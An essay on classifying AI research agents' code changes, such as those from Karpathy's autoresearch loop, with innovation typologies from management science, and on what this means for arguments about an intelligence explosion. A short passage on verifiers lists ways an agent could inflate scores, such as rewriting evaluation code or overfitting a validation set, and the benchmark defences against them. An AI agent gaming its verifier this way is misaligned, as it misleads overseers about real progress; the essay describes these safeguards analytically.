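# Grading AI agents' research contributions with innovation typologies from management science

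## What research agents change, and why the kind of change matters

An AI research agent is a language model with tools for editing and running code. It repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, runs an experiment to test the change, and decides what to try next. Such agents now do work that machine-learning researchers used to do by hand, and evaluators mostly judge them by how far they raise a benchmark score. The score measures the size of an improvement but doesn't show whether the agent adjusted a setting, swapped one well-known part for another, or had an idea nobody had before. Management scholars faced a similar problem with products and firms, and they classify innovations as incremental, modular, architectural or radical according to how they change a product's parts and the links between them. Evaluators could in principle use the same typology to grade what agents produce.

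### One turn of the loop

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. It gives an agent a small working program that trains a language model on a single graphics processor, and lets the agent experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The program has three main files. The first prepares the data and holds the evaluation code, and nobody changes it. The second contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers as it learns), and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions written by the human.

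In each turn, the agent reads the training file and guesses, for example, that the model would learn faster with a higher learning rate, which is the size of the step the optimizer takes at each update. It edits that line and runs the program, which trains a model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then tests the model on text held back from training and prints one number, the validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of that text. A lower number is better. If the number improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the old file and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night.

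The fixed five-minute limit let Karpathy compare any two runs on the same machine, whatever the agent changed between them. It also ties the result to that machine, since a faster processor fits more training into five minutes and may favor a different design. Little in the recipe is specific to language models. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces it to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and applies it to aligning recordings of Quran recitation with the text.

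In one overnight run, VentureBeat reports, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a little under 3%. Karpathy then left an agent running for two days, and it tried about 700 changes, of which roughly 20 helped. Applied together to a larger model, those changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned.

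Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* relays Karpathy's list of the fixes. The agent added a multiplier that sharpens attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words. It widened the stretch of text that some attention layers cover, and it applied regularization, a guard against overfitting, to a part of the model that had none. It corrected two constants in the optimizer. It also retuned the model's starting values and the schedule for weight decay, which keeps the model's weights from growing too large. These repairs are useful, and most of them adjust something that was already in the file.

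Some critics therefore complained that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to search automatically for good settings and network designs (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because in his loop a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and has access to the internet. That is a fair reply about what an agent can write, but the only way to find out whether its actual edits go beyond a search over settings is to read them.

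### Changes, baselines and verifiers

A research change is the difference between the artifact an agent or researcher starts from (code, a training recipe, a method) and the one they submit. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of agents running Karpathy's loop, shows several changes that the loop accepted. In iteration 14 of one run, the agent changed an optimizer constant from 0.95 to 0.97. In iteration 27, it replaced LayerNorm, a standard component that keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, with RMSNorm, a standard alternative. Both edits are only a few lines long.

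The baseline is whatever one compares the submission with, and it affects how much a gain means. A 2% gain over the best published method might merit a paper, while the same gain over a weak starting point takes an afternoon. In autoresearch, the baseline changes whenever the agent keeps an edit, because the next edit starts from there. One can therefore treat either a single edit or all the edits since the previous evening as the research change, and the two may not look alike. Benchmarks usually fix the baseline in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, gives a deliberately weak submission a score of 0 on each task and the best attempt by a human expert a score of 1. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 140 machine-learning research tasks, uses published methods as baselines and scores the worst of them 0 and the best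 0.5.

The verifier is the program that scores the submission, and the verifier score is the number it returns. The agent must not control the verifier. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) builds in this separation by having the agents propose and edit while only the evaluator measures the results. The score can still mislead. After autoresearch came out, a participant in the project's online discussion asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. An agent that tries 700 edits against the same validation text will keep some because they happen to suit that text. Jaffe and Sherburn guard against this by showing the agent a score on one set of data and taking the final result from another set, whose scores the agent never sees.

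### Two changes with the same score

Suppose a training program needs 100 hours to bring a model to a given accuracy. One agent raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0004, which cuts the time to 98 hours. A second agent keeps the original learning rate but rewrites the training objective, the formula that defines what counts as an error and so what the model learns to do. It replaces next-word prediction with an objective that nobody has published, and this also cuts the time to 98 hours. The verifier returns the same number for both changes, so a table of results would show only two gains of 2%.

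The two gains probably differ in how much further improvement they can lead to. A learning rate is a single setting with a best value, and after a few more trials the agent will have found it or come so close that any remaining difference is noise. The 2% is therefore likely to be most of what tuning the learning rate can add. The new objective has settings of its own that nobody has tuned yet, and other researchers may apply it to other models, though it may fail on all of them. The second agent has only a first measurement, so nobody knows how large the total gain will be.

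None of this makes the new objective the better change, and whoever pays for the 100 hours has no reason to prefer it. Novelty is how far a change departs from what some audience knew at some date, and impact is how much the change improves results or alters later work. A change can have one without the other. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent that raised its result on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, by 27 percentage points. About four-fifths of that gain came from the first change that the loop accepted, which added a feedforward sublayer to each block of the network. The change had a very large impact, but the agent had taken the idea from the published literature, so it had almost no novelty, at least for anyone who knows the field.

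The loop itself may also favor small corrections over new objectives. A new objective that would improve results after a week of adjustment can easily do worse in its first five-minute run, and the loop discards whatever does worse. A small correction to a setting doesn't need that week of adjustment to show its benefit. If agents in such loops turn out to submit mostly small corrections, the discard rule may be part of the reason.

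A better verifier can do the sorting only up to a point. Lyu and colleagues list ways to raise a score without a better method: rewriting the evaluation code, exploiting training settings that all the competing methods share, or making the model bigger. Their benchmark blocks these by freezing the evaluation code, limiting edits to the component under study, holding the shared settings within fixed ranges and capping the model's size. It also requires a method to work in at least three settings, so a trick that helps in only one gets little credit. These checks rule out much false progress, but a clever recombination of known methods can pass all of them, as can a new mechanism. Lyu and colleagues still needed human experts to assess which kind each submission was. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and adds a separate analysis of the novelty of 252 solutions to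 its measurements of performance.

A change can carry over to a larger model and still be an adjustment. This was true of most of Karpathy's 20 changes, which carried over to a model twice as deep.

### The intelligence explosion

Much of the interest in what agents change comes from an old argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good had given a shorter version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument relies on each system building another that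 is better at building systems. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the essay counts Karpathy's experiment among its minor early examples. Kahn is more reserved, since the agent in autoresearch was improving a different and much smaller model, not itself. The version that now gets the most attention is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving software without additional hardware.

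Whether agents refine or invent matters to this argument because refinements to a given design tend to run out, as they did with the learning rate above. If the agents' gains all come from tuning, progress might speed up for a while and level off once the designs that people supplied are well tuned. Jaffe and Sherburn note that forecasts of AI-accelerated research treat the ability to propose novel ideas as key to an acceleration that sustains itself, and that their own measured trend may slow if further progress requires such ideas. Good seems to have expected invention. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

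However, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the route that most worries Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, in which AI systems get around a shortage of computing power by making software far more efficient. Its examples are better training curricula, streamlined experiments and smaller models that perform nearly as well. Many refinements might supply all of these. How much invention an intelligence explosion needs, if any, depends on how quickly each kind of improvement runs out, and the growth models that economists and forecasters use differ on that.

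The question has become more pressing as scores have risen, but it has not been answered. By Jaffe and Sherburn's central estimate, the best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental computing time as the best human attempts to reach a comparable score. But when the AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model, it found them very good at testing many settings and combining known methods, and poor at coming up with new ideas on their own.

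### What a grading would have to establish

People who read the same research change may not always agree on its type. They would surely agree about the learning rate, but the new objective is harder to classify because one reader may see a new principle and another a known formula with a term added. If such disagreements are common, a result like "5% of agents' changes are radical" depends as much on who classified the changes as on what the agents did.

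Human researchers also spend much of their time on refinement, so an agent's share of incremental changes should be compared with theirs. Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's changes were incremental. That would count against the agent if the figure for human researchers were five in ten, but would mean very little if it were nine in ten for them too.

A shortage of radical changes from research agents matters for an intelligence explosion only if the explosion depends on such changes, or if the smaller kinds of change run out too early.

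No known study grades agents' output with the management typology. The closest evidence comes from schemes that AI evaluators built for their own purposes. Jaffe and Sherburn sort submissions into Tuned, Composed, Modified and Invented, mainly by how much of each one already exists in the literature. *Beneath the Diff* classifies edits by the area they touch, such as optimizer, architecture, data or regularization, so swapping LayerNorm for RMSNorm counts as "architecture" even though both are standard. The management typology classifies a change by its effect on the parts of a system and on the connections between them. An idea's novelty in the literature doesn't determine that effect. For example, a component taken from a ten-year-old paper can rearrange a system thoroughly.

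## Incremental and radical innovation

The four types grew out of an older distinction between incremental innovation, which improves an existing design, and radical innovation, which departs from that design in some significant way. Management scholars have measured this departure in different ways, including how much it disrupts a business, how much new knowledge it contains and how large a technical lead it gives. A change can be radical on one measure and trivial on another, so anyone grading an AI agent's work with these terms has to choose a measure first.

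### Upheaval in the product life cycle

In the 1970s William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT asked how a company's innovations change as it grows. Their 1978 article divides the life of a product into three phases. In the fluid phase, a few firms compete on what the product can do and often make major changes to it. In the transitional phase, rising sales force them to rebuild their production processes. By the specific phase, the products are nearly identical and the firms compete on cost. Most changes are then incremental and bring "cumulative improvement in productivity and quality", according to the article's table, which Utterback reprints in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*.

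Abernathy and Utterback identified radical change by what it demands of a company. Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010) quotes their description of new products that "require reorientation of corporate goals or production facilities". Such products tend to originate outside firms with settled production methods, and those firms tend to reject the ones that arise inside. According to Utterback's chapter, a radical innovation can create new businesses and "transform or destroy existing ones".

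Their evidence came from historical case studies, and Utterback concedes that such data are "necessarily incomplete". One case was the DC-3, which Douglas Aircraft introduced in 1936. No major innovation in commercial aircraft design followed until the jets of the 1950s. In the meantime manufacturers stretched and refined the DC-3 design, and airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile fell by another 50%. Abernathy and Utterback already considered incremental innovation important in 1978. For products such as light bulbs, paper and steel, they credited minor improvements with more than half of the total economic gain, because there were so many of them.

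*Where is Abernathy and Utterback Model?* (Akiike, 2013) shows that the model in this article doesn't explicitly contain the idea of a dominant design, the standard version of a product that ends the early experimentation. Many later scholars cite the article for that idea anyway. Abernathy and Utterback developed the full model over three works, and the article's well-known diagram appears before the title page and isn't explained in the text.

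### New knowledge

In *The Adoption of Radical and Incremental Innovations* (1986), Robert Dewar and Jane Dutton studied technical process innovations, which are new ways of making things. They call such an innovation radical if the technology contains "a high degree of new knowledge" and incremental if it contains a low degree.

Dewar and Dutton used a sample of 40 footwear manufacturers to test whether different factors explain the adoption of incremental and radical innovations. Firms with more technical specialists were more likely to adopt both kinds, and larger firms were more likely to adopt radical innovations. They found no association between the adoption of either kind and decentralized decision-making, managers' attitudes to change or exposure to outside information.

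This definition classifies an innovation by how much new knowledge it contains, regardless of how well it works. A shoemaking machine that halves costs with a familiar mechanism is still incremental. The definition sets no threshold between a low and a high degree of new knowledge, so a researcher has to choose one.

Two years earlier, Ettlie, Bridges and O'Keefe (1984), in *Organization Strategy and Structural Differences for Radical Versus Incremental Innovation*, had used a similar-sounding definition. In their study of the food processing industry, an innovation is radical if its technology is a clear and risky departure from existing practice. But an innovation can depart from practice without adding to knowledge, as when a firm adopts a method that has sat unused in a journal for ten years. This distinction matters for AI agents because they can draw on a huge published literature.

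### Technical leaps and the skills of firms

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) define a technological discontinuity in two steps, both of which Rothaermel and Hill (2005) quote in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*. The first step concerns the size of the technical lead. An advance is a discontinuity if it is so large that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive" with it.

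This test is demanding. In the earlier example, two changes each cut a training run from 100 hours to 98. A rival can match either one by running the old recipe for two more hours, so neither is a discontinuity, even though one is based on an objective that nobody had published.

The second step sorts discontinuities by how they affect firms already in the industry. Competence-destroying discontinuities force firms to learn unfamiliar skills, both to design the product and to manufacture it. Competence-enhancing ones "build on existing know-how within a product class" and leave the old skills useful. Electronic calculators were competence-destroying because they devalued what makers of electromechanical calculators knew about building the machines. They also devalued those firms' service and sales networks, since electronic calculators rarely broke down and any office-equipment shop could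 sell them.

Tushman and Anderson tested the idea on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their paper, they expected a competence-destroying change to bring many new firms into an industry and a competence-enhancing one to strengthen the firms already there. The data supported the basic hypotheses. The test was somewhat narrow because the airlines had no competence-destroying change to study.

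Later work suggests that the effect on firms depends on more than the technology itself. Rothaermel and Hill followed established firms over 26 years in four industries, each of which went through a change that destroyed the firms' research skills. As a group, the firms did worse than before where newcomers could buy on the open market everything they needed to sell the new technology, but better where selling it took specialized assets that the established firms already owned. Drug companies, for example, formed alliances with biotechnology start-ups that needed their help to reach the market.

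Firms also fail at technologies they understand well. Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, reviewed many cases and found that most threatened firms took part in the new technology, often as leaders, but kept putting most of their money into the old one. IBM's laboratories were years ahead of others in developing RISC, a simpler and faster processor design, but Sun Microsystems brought a RISC workstation to market three years before IBM did. Someone who judged the novelty of RISC by the trouble it caused IBM would wrongly conclude that IBM knew little about it.

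### The digital camera under each definition

The first working portable digital camera dates from the second half of the 1970s. It captured images with electronic light detectors instead of film, at a resolution of 0.01 megapixels and a shutter speed of 23 seconds. In *More or the same?*, Verhoeven, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) use it as an example of a new technological principle that at first performed far worse than the technology it would replace.

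The digital camera was radical from the start by Dewar and Dutton's definition, because it contained a great deal of new knowledge. It wasn't a discontinuity by Tushman and Anderson's definition, because film cameras were better and didn't need improvement to stay competitive. It also had no effect on camera firms at the time. Digital cameras took a dominant share of the market only after 2000, when the principle was already a quarter of a century old. The models that displaced film succeeded because of a long series of later improvements, many of them incremental.

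Ride-hailing apps are close to the reverse case. They combined existing mobile internet, satellite positioning and cars, and about a decade after the first ride-hailing companies appeared, online booking made up 58% of US taxi sales. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) called the two-way distinction incomplete because of similar cases, in which a modest technical change had dramatic competitive effects, and added the modular and architectural types.

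### New to whom

Even the new-knowledge definition must specify to whom the knowledge is new. Abernathy and Utterback had noticed that one firm's new product is often another firm's new production equipment, so the same machine counts as a different kind of innovation for its maker and its buyer. In a 2002 review of the literature on product innovation, Rosanna Garcia and Roger Calantone argued more generally that a claim of newness means little unless it specifies to whom something is new and in what respect. An innovation may be new to the world or to an industry, which they call the macro level, or only to one firm or its customers, which they call the micro level. The technology, the market, or both may be new.

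Garcia and Calantone proposed calling an innovation radical if it brings a discontinuity in both technology and market, "really new" if it brings one in only one of the two, and incremental if it brings neither. Verhoeven and colleagues object that this scheme doesn't always separate novelty from impact. The objection seems right, because one can examine a technology for new principles as soon as somebody builds it, but can identify a new market only when people start buying.

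Despite the objection, it still matters to whom an innovation is new, and this applies directly to research agents. When the agent in Karpathy's loop replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, the component was new to that training file but already familiar to people who work on language models. It may not have been new to the agent either, since the underlying model's training data probably included RMSNorm. A grader who calls the swap novel because the file had never contained RMSNorm is answering a different question from one who calls it routine because the field has used it for years, so the two may not actually disagree.

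### Missing and conflicting definitions

Two decades of further work have not settled the vocabulary. Verhoeven and colleagues collected 4,407 articles, published between 1985 and mid-2022, that mention innovation together with "radical", "disruptive", "discontinuous" or "breakthrough", and compared the works those articles cite. If the four words named four different subjects, their literatures should draw on different sources, but they mostly draw on the same ones. Counting only works that the whole set cites at least ten times, 82% of those cited by articles on either radical or disruptive innovation are cited by both groups. The overlap is lowest between disruptive and breakthrough innovation, at 54%.

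The team then read 60 of the most cited papers and recorded how each defines its term. Twelve give no definition, and the other 48 define the term by novelty, impact or both.

| Term | Papers | No definition | Novelty only | Both | Impact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 13 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Radical | 15 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Discontinuous | 11 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Disruptive | 21 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

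Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the field has no consensus about which term names which concept. That's fair, though the definitions do show some patterns. Every paper that defines "breakthrough" includes impact, and 11 of the 13 that define "radical" include novelty. But 6 of those 13 require impact, either with novelty or alone, so readers have to check a study's definition to know whether a failed invention could count as "radical". The meaning of "discontinuous" has changed the most. Tushman and Anderson defined a discontinuity by its lead in performance, but most of the later papers that define the word use novelty alone.

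The figure for "disruptive" probably overstates the confusion. The team says it excluded papers in which exceptional innovation is a side issue, but its list includes a study of passenger loyalty to low-cost airlines and a review of supply-chain resilience. Researchers who write about such subjects may have had little reason to define the term.

Verhoeven and colleagues propose treating novelty and impact as separate quantities and giving each term one meaning. "Radical" would mean that an innovation introduces a completely new technological principle. "Breakthrough" would mean an exceptional gain in performance. "Discontinuous" would describe an effect on what established firms know and own, and "disruptive" would apply when that effect also makes those firms lose a large part of their market.

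They support the separation with cases in which novelty and impact were decades apart. Researchers showed in 1990 that injected messenger RNA could make an animal's cells produce a chosen protein. The first successful vaccines to use this principle came thirty years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. One critical step in between was replacing a single building block of the RNA, uridine, with a close relative that doesn't provoke the immune system. A definition that mixes novelty with impact provides no good way to score either the 1990 result or the substitution.

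### Grading a change on the day it appears

Someone grading an agent's change the morning after it was submitted can use Dewar and Dutton's definition, because it requires only the change itself and a record of what a stated audience already knew. Ettlie, Bridges and O'Keefe's definition requires a record of what people in the field do. The grader can also ask whether the change introduces a new principle, although probably few changes would pass that test. A grader who misses an old paper will get the answer wrong, but the facts needed to get it right were available that morning.

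Koen Frenken and Matthijs Punt (2023) argue, according to Verhoeven and colleagues' summary, that novelty becomes apparent only as an innovation spreads and people come to see it as a new category. Experts do sometimes recognize an innovation as the first of a family only after similar ones have appeared. That is a reason to record the grade with its date and the audience it assumes, and perhaps to review it later, but it doesn't seem a reason to delay grading.

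A grader can apply only part of Tushman and Anderson's definition early on. The grader can measure a lead in performance at once, and engineers can say fairly soon whether the new method requires skills they lack. But the claim that no improvement to the older method could ever close the gap is a forecast, and testing it may take years of work on that method. The grader can't apply the definitions that rely on reoriented companies, new markets or displaced firms until those changes have happened.

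Impact is a little easier to observe in AI research than in the camera business because the verifier returns a score within minutes. But as with the camera, no one knows yet whether other researchers will build on the change.

Defining "radical" to include impact would also bias the count, because every new idea that failed would be left out. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that studies of firms that pursue novelty have drawn overly optimistic conclusions for this reason. The same definition could hide an agent's attempts at new ideas. An agent that tried fifty unpublished mechanisms without success would be credited with no radical innovations, the same as an agent that adjusted the learning rate fifty times.

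## Architectural innovation and the four-way typology

In the mid-1970s Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, faced rivals selling much smaller and more reliable copiers. These machines required little new science or engineering, yet Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. RCA also failed to exploit technology it knew well. Its engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, and for many years made them under license from RCA. Henderson and Clark concluded that such companies understood every part of a product but failed to build a new version of it because they had stopped learning how the parts worked together.

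### Components and linkages

Henderson and Clark define a component as a physically distinct portion of a product that embodies a core design concept and performs a well-defined function. Their main example is a room fan, whose components include the blade, motor, blade guard, control system and housing. A core design concept is the basic choice about how to do a job. A designer could turn the blade in several ways, and the choice to use an electric motor is the core concept. The particular motor in the fan is one implementation of that concept, so a stronger electric motor is a new component based on an old concept.

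Linkages are the ways a product's components interact, and its architecture is the overall arrangement of components and linkages. (In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the design of a neural network.) A fan maker needs both component knowledge, such as how to build a good motor, and architectural knowledge about how the parts fit together, such as how large a motor a given blade needs to move enough air.

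Companies don't keep learning about components and about how they fit together at the same rate. Early car manufacturers tried gasoline, electric and steam engines, and both steering wheels and tillers. Once the industry had settled on a dominant design, engineers no longer reconsidered the gasoline engine with each new model. Firms then competed by improving components, and their knowledge of how the components fit together became a set of habits.

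### The two-by-two table

Henderson and Clark sort innovations by two questions: whether the change reinforces or overturns the core concepts, and whether it alters the linkages.

| | Core concepts reinforced | Core concepts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **Linkages unchanged** | Incremental: a better blade or a more powerful motor | Modular: a digital dialing device in place of an analog one |
| **Linkages changed** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

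The fan examples assume a company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated to reduce noise. A better blade is incremental because it does the same job in the same way and in the same place. Central air conditioning is radical because it uses compressors and refrigerants, which involve technical disciplines new to the company, and connects the components in new ways.

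The portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan, but it is smaller, and the motor sits in the room beside the blade. The designer has to work out again how motor size and blade dimensions affect airflow, and how the weight of the housing affects the blade's performance. A company that already knows how to make blades and motors may not notice that it has to relearn how the parts work together.

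Henderson and Clark illustrate the modular cell with a telephone instead of a fan. For a fan, the equivalent might be a motor that works on a different principle but fits the old mounting and turns the blade at the old speed.

Components can also change in an architectural innovation. A change in the size of one part often triggers the rearrangement, as in the portable fan. The innovation is still architectural if the concept behind each part stays the same.

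All four labels depend on the starting product. For a company that already made portable fans, a portable fan with a better blade would be incremental. The labels, like Dewar and Dutton's definition, don't depend on how well the new product works or sells.

### The aligner industry

Henderson and Clark tested the idea by studying makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to manufacture computer chips. The chip maker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The aligner then positions a mask carrying the circuit pattern over the wafer, holds both still and shines light through the mask to expose the resist. A chip may need twenty layers made this way, each precisely aligned with the one before.

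They collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and sent the interviewees written histories of the firms to correct.

Over this period the smallest feature an aligner could print shrank from 15 or 20 microns to less than half a micron in some machines. The core concepts stayed the same (visible light, a device to focus it, an optical alignment system and a mechanism to hold the mask and wafer), but their arrangement changed four times. The table gives the leading firm's share of each generation's total sales through 1986, and the share of the previous generation's leader.

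| Generation | How it exposes the wafer | Leader | Previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the mask's image, scanning the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image, one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
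| Second stepper | Larger lens, with alignment at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The second stepper was still new in 1986, so its final market shares may have been different. But no firm led two generations in a row, even though the established firm had nearly always invested heavily in the next one.

Kasper Instruments shows how this could happen. By 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and that year it introduced the first one that could also work in proximity mode. In a contact aligner, the gap-setting mechanism only separates the mask from the wafer during alignment, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask parallel to the wafer and at a precise height during the exposure. How well it does so depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified its old mechanism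 only slightly. Customers rarely used the proximity mode, and sales declined until the company left the industry in 1981.

### Channels, filters and strategies

Henderson and Clark trace these failures to where an established company keeps its architectural knowledge, starting with its communication channels. In a fan company, the people who design motors and the people who design blades may report to the same supervisor and meet every week, because motors and blades affect each other. If a new design makes some other interaction more important, the two groups will keep meeting and may talk about the wrong things. GCA had organized its engineers by component, with channels between departments that followed the layout of its first stepper. Part of Nikon's advance was how the optical system connected to the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding that connection.

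Information filters are habits of ignoring what has not mattered before. Designers of fan controls learn that they need to know a motor's torque but not its material. When Kasper's customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with its contact aligners. When Canon's proximity aligner appeared, a Kasper team judged it by criteria developed for contact machines and called it "merely a copy". The team missed the redesigned gap mechanism because it didn't consider the mechanism important.

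Engineers also have problem-solving strategies, which begin with whatever worked last time. In the 1970s one carmaker used its traditional methods to design an engine hood from a new, thinner and lighter steel. In testing, the hood vibrated with the engine. The old methods had worked well with the old steel, but nobody fully understood why.

### A description and a prediction

The paper classifies technical changes by whether they alter core concepts, linkages or both. It also predicts that established firms will have trouble with changes to the linkages because they won't recognize these changes. Later writers often conflate the description with the prediction.

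The aligner history supports the prediction, but less strongly than the table of leaders suggests. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, so its history can't show how often firms handle such changes well. Leaders also lost their position for other reasons. The first successful manufacturer, Kulicke and Soffa, held nearly the whole market for nine years, then lost it to Cobilt and Kasper, which also sold mainly contact aligners. Kasper had manufacturing problems and several rapid changes of top management.

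Further work on the same industry supports the prediction somewhat more firmly. In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) found that established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, but that their research on radical innovation was significantly less productive. "Radical" has a different meaning here. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, every innovation in the data was incremental in the economic sense, and some were radical only in the organizational sense. Those radical innovations are presumably the generational changes that the 1990 paper calls architectural.

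Adner and Kapoor (2008), in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, explained who wins in this industry without reference to departments. They followed it through nine generations to 2005, partly with Henderson's data. Being first with a new generation was a bigger advantage when the hard problems lay in components that suppliers had to provide, and a smaller one when they lay in complements, meaning products that customers had to obtain separately. For a new airliner, the engines are components and larger airport facilities are complements. This doesn't contradict Henderson and Clark, since Adner and Kapoor ask about pioneers rather than established firms, but it does mean that an innovation's cell in the table is only one of the things that determine who profits from it. Some established firms also survive architectural and even radical change, and *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous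 Innovation* (2004) aims to explain how.

Wolter and Veloso (2008), in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, argue that innovation typologies have mostly explained events after the fact and will prove their value only if they yield testable predictions. They use the four types to predict whether a manufacturer will make its own parts or buy them, and they restate the table in terms of two older distinctions. An innovation is systemic if it forces significant changes in other parts of the product and autonomous if it doesn't, and it is either competence-enhancing or competence-destroying in Tushman and Anderson's sense. Architectural innovation then becomes systemic and competence-enhancing. This label omits the competence that architectural innovation destroys, although Henderson and Clark thought its essence was that it leaves a firm's knowledge of components useful while making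 its knowledge of their arrangement obsolete. The restatement also makes half of the table impossible to fill in without knowing the firm's skills.

### An innovator without departments

The description is easy to apply to an AI research agent's work. It requires a starting version, a changed version and an agreed list of components, whether a company, a person or a language model made the change.

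The prediction loses much of its basis for a single agent that can edit a whole program, because such an agent has no motor group, blade group or weekly meeting, and no market position to lose. Some systems do divide research among specialist agents, and these might reproduce the problem. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested the related idea that products tend to mirror the structure of the organizations that develop them, but an agent working alone has no organizational structure for its designs to mirror.

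Filters and strategies are another matter, because they don't need an organization. Henderson and Clark compare them to the tendency of individuals to hold on to beliefs that new information should lead them to give up. A later study suggests that whole communities of experts can do the same. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined why experts had wrongly predicted the end of optical lithography since 1977. They relied on a standard formula for the smallest image that an aligner can focus:

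resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens and the resist, among other things. The experts put k₁ at about 1.0, the numerical aperture at no more than about 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength at about 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

They also had a reason to rule out larger lenses. Depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp, equals 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture squared. A larger lens therefore reduces the depth of focus faster than it improves the resolution. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k₁ at 1.0, this is impossible if the numerical aperture exceeds about 0.17.

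The formulas were correct, but their inputs changed. During the 1980s lens makers produced much larger lenses, chip makers learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, and better resists helped bring k₁ down to 0.8 in production. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, and optical machines still dominated the industry. Henderson attributes the bad forecasts to years of incremental work on one design, which led people to mistake the current performance of lenses, resists and customers for fixed limits.

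The experts were spread across an industry, so one company's reporting lines can't explain their mistake. An agent that had learned lithography from the publications of 1977 would probably have absorbed the same assumptions. Language models plausibly pick up similar ones from the literature they train on, though the history of aligners can't show that they do. If so, the prediction for agents would be that they seldom propose changes to linkages that their sources treat as settled, or that they replace a component without adjusting the parts that depend on it. Researchers could check both by examining what agents submit.

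### Whether components and linkages can be separated

The table is useful only if one can tell a change in a component from a change in its linkages. Kasper's case raises doubt about this, because a good proximity aligner required both a more accurate gap-setting mechanism and a new understanding of how that mechanism worked with the rest of the machine.

Tuna, Brusoni and Schulze (2019), in *Architectural knowledge generation*, examined the problem at a company they call Incuba, which makes incubators for the pharmaceutical industry. Incuba wanted to redesign its main product to work 30% faster and cost 30% less. The incubator has three main modules: a sterile chamber, a chemical unit that produces the right conditions inside it, and a filter that keeps out contaminants. At first, teams developed ideas for these modules largely independently, gaining knowledge of the components but probably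 none of the architecture.

The separation ended when they began building prototypes. One new design used three filters instead of one, which changed the air pressure in the chamber, so the chamber needed a stronger seal. Testing the filters therefore also meant testing how they connected to the chamber. Tuna and colleagues conclude that Incuba could not have developed the two kinds of knowledge independently. They tie this conclusion to products whose parts depend on each other in hidden ways, and they base it on a single firm. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) had reached a compatible result for aircraft engine controls in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*. Firms in that field needed to know more than their own tasks required, partly because the interactions within the product were unpredictable.

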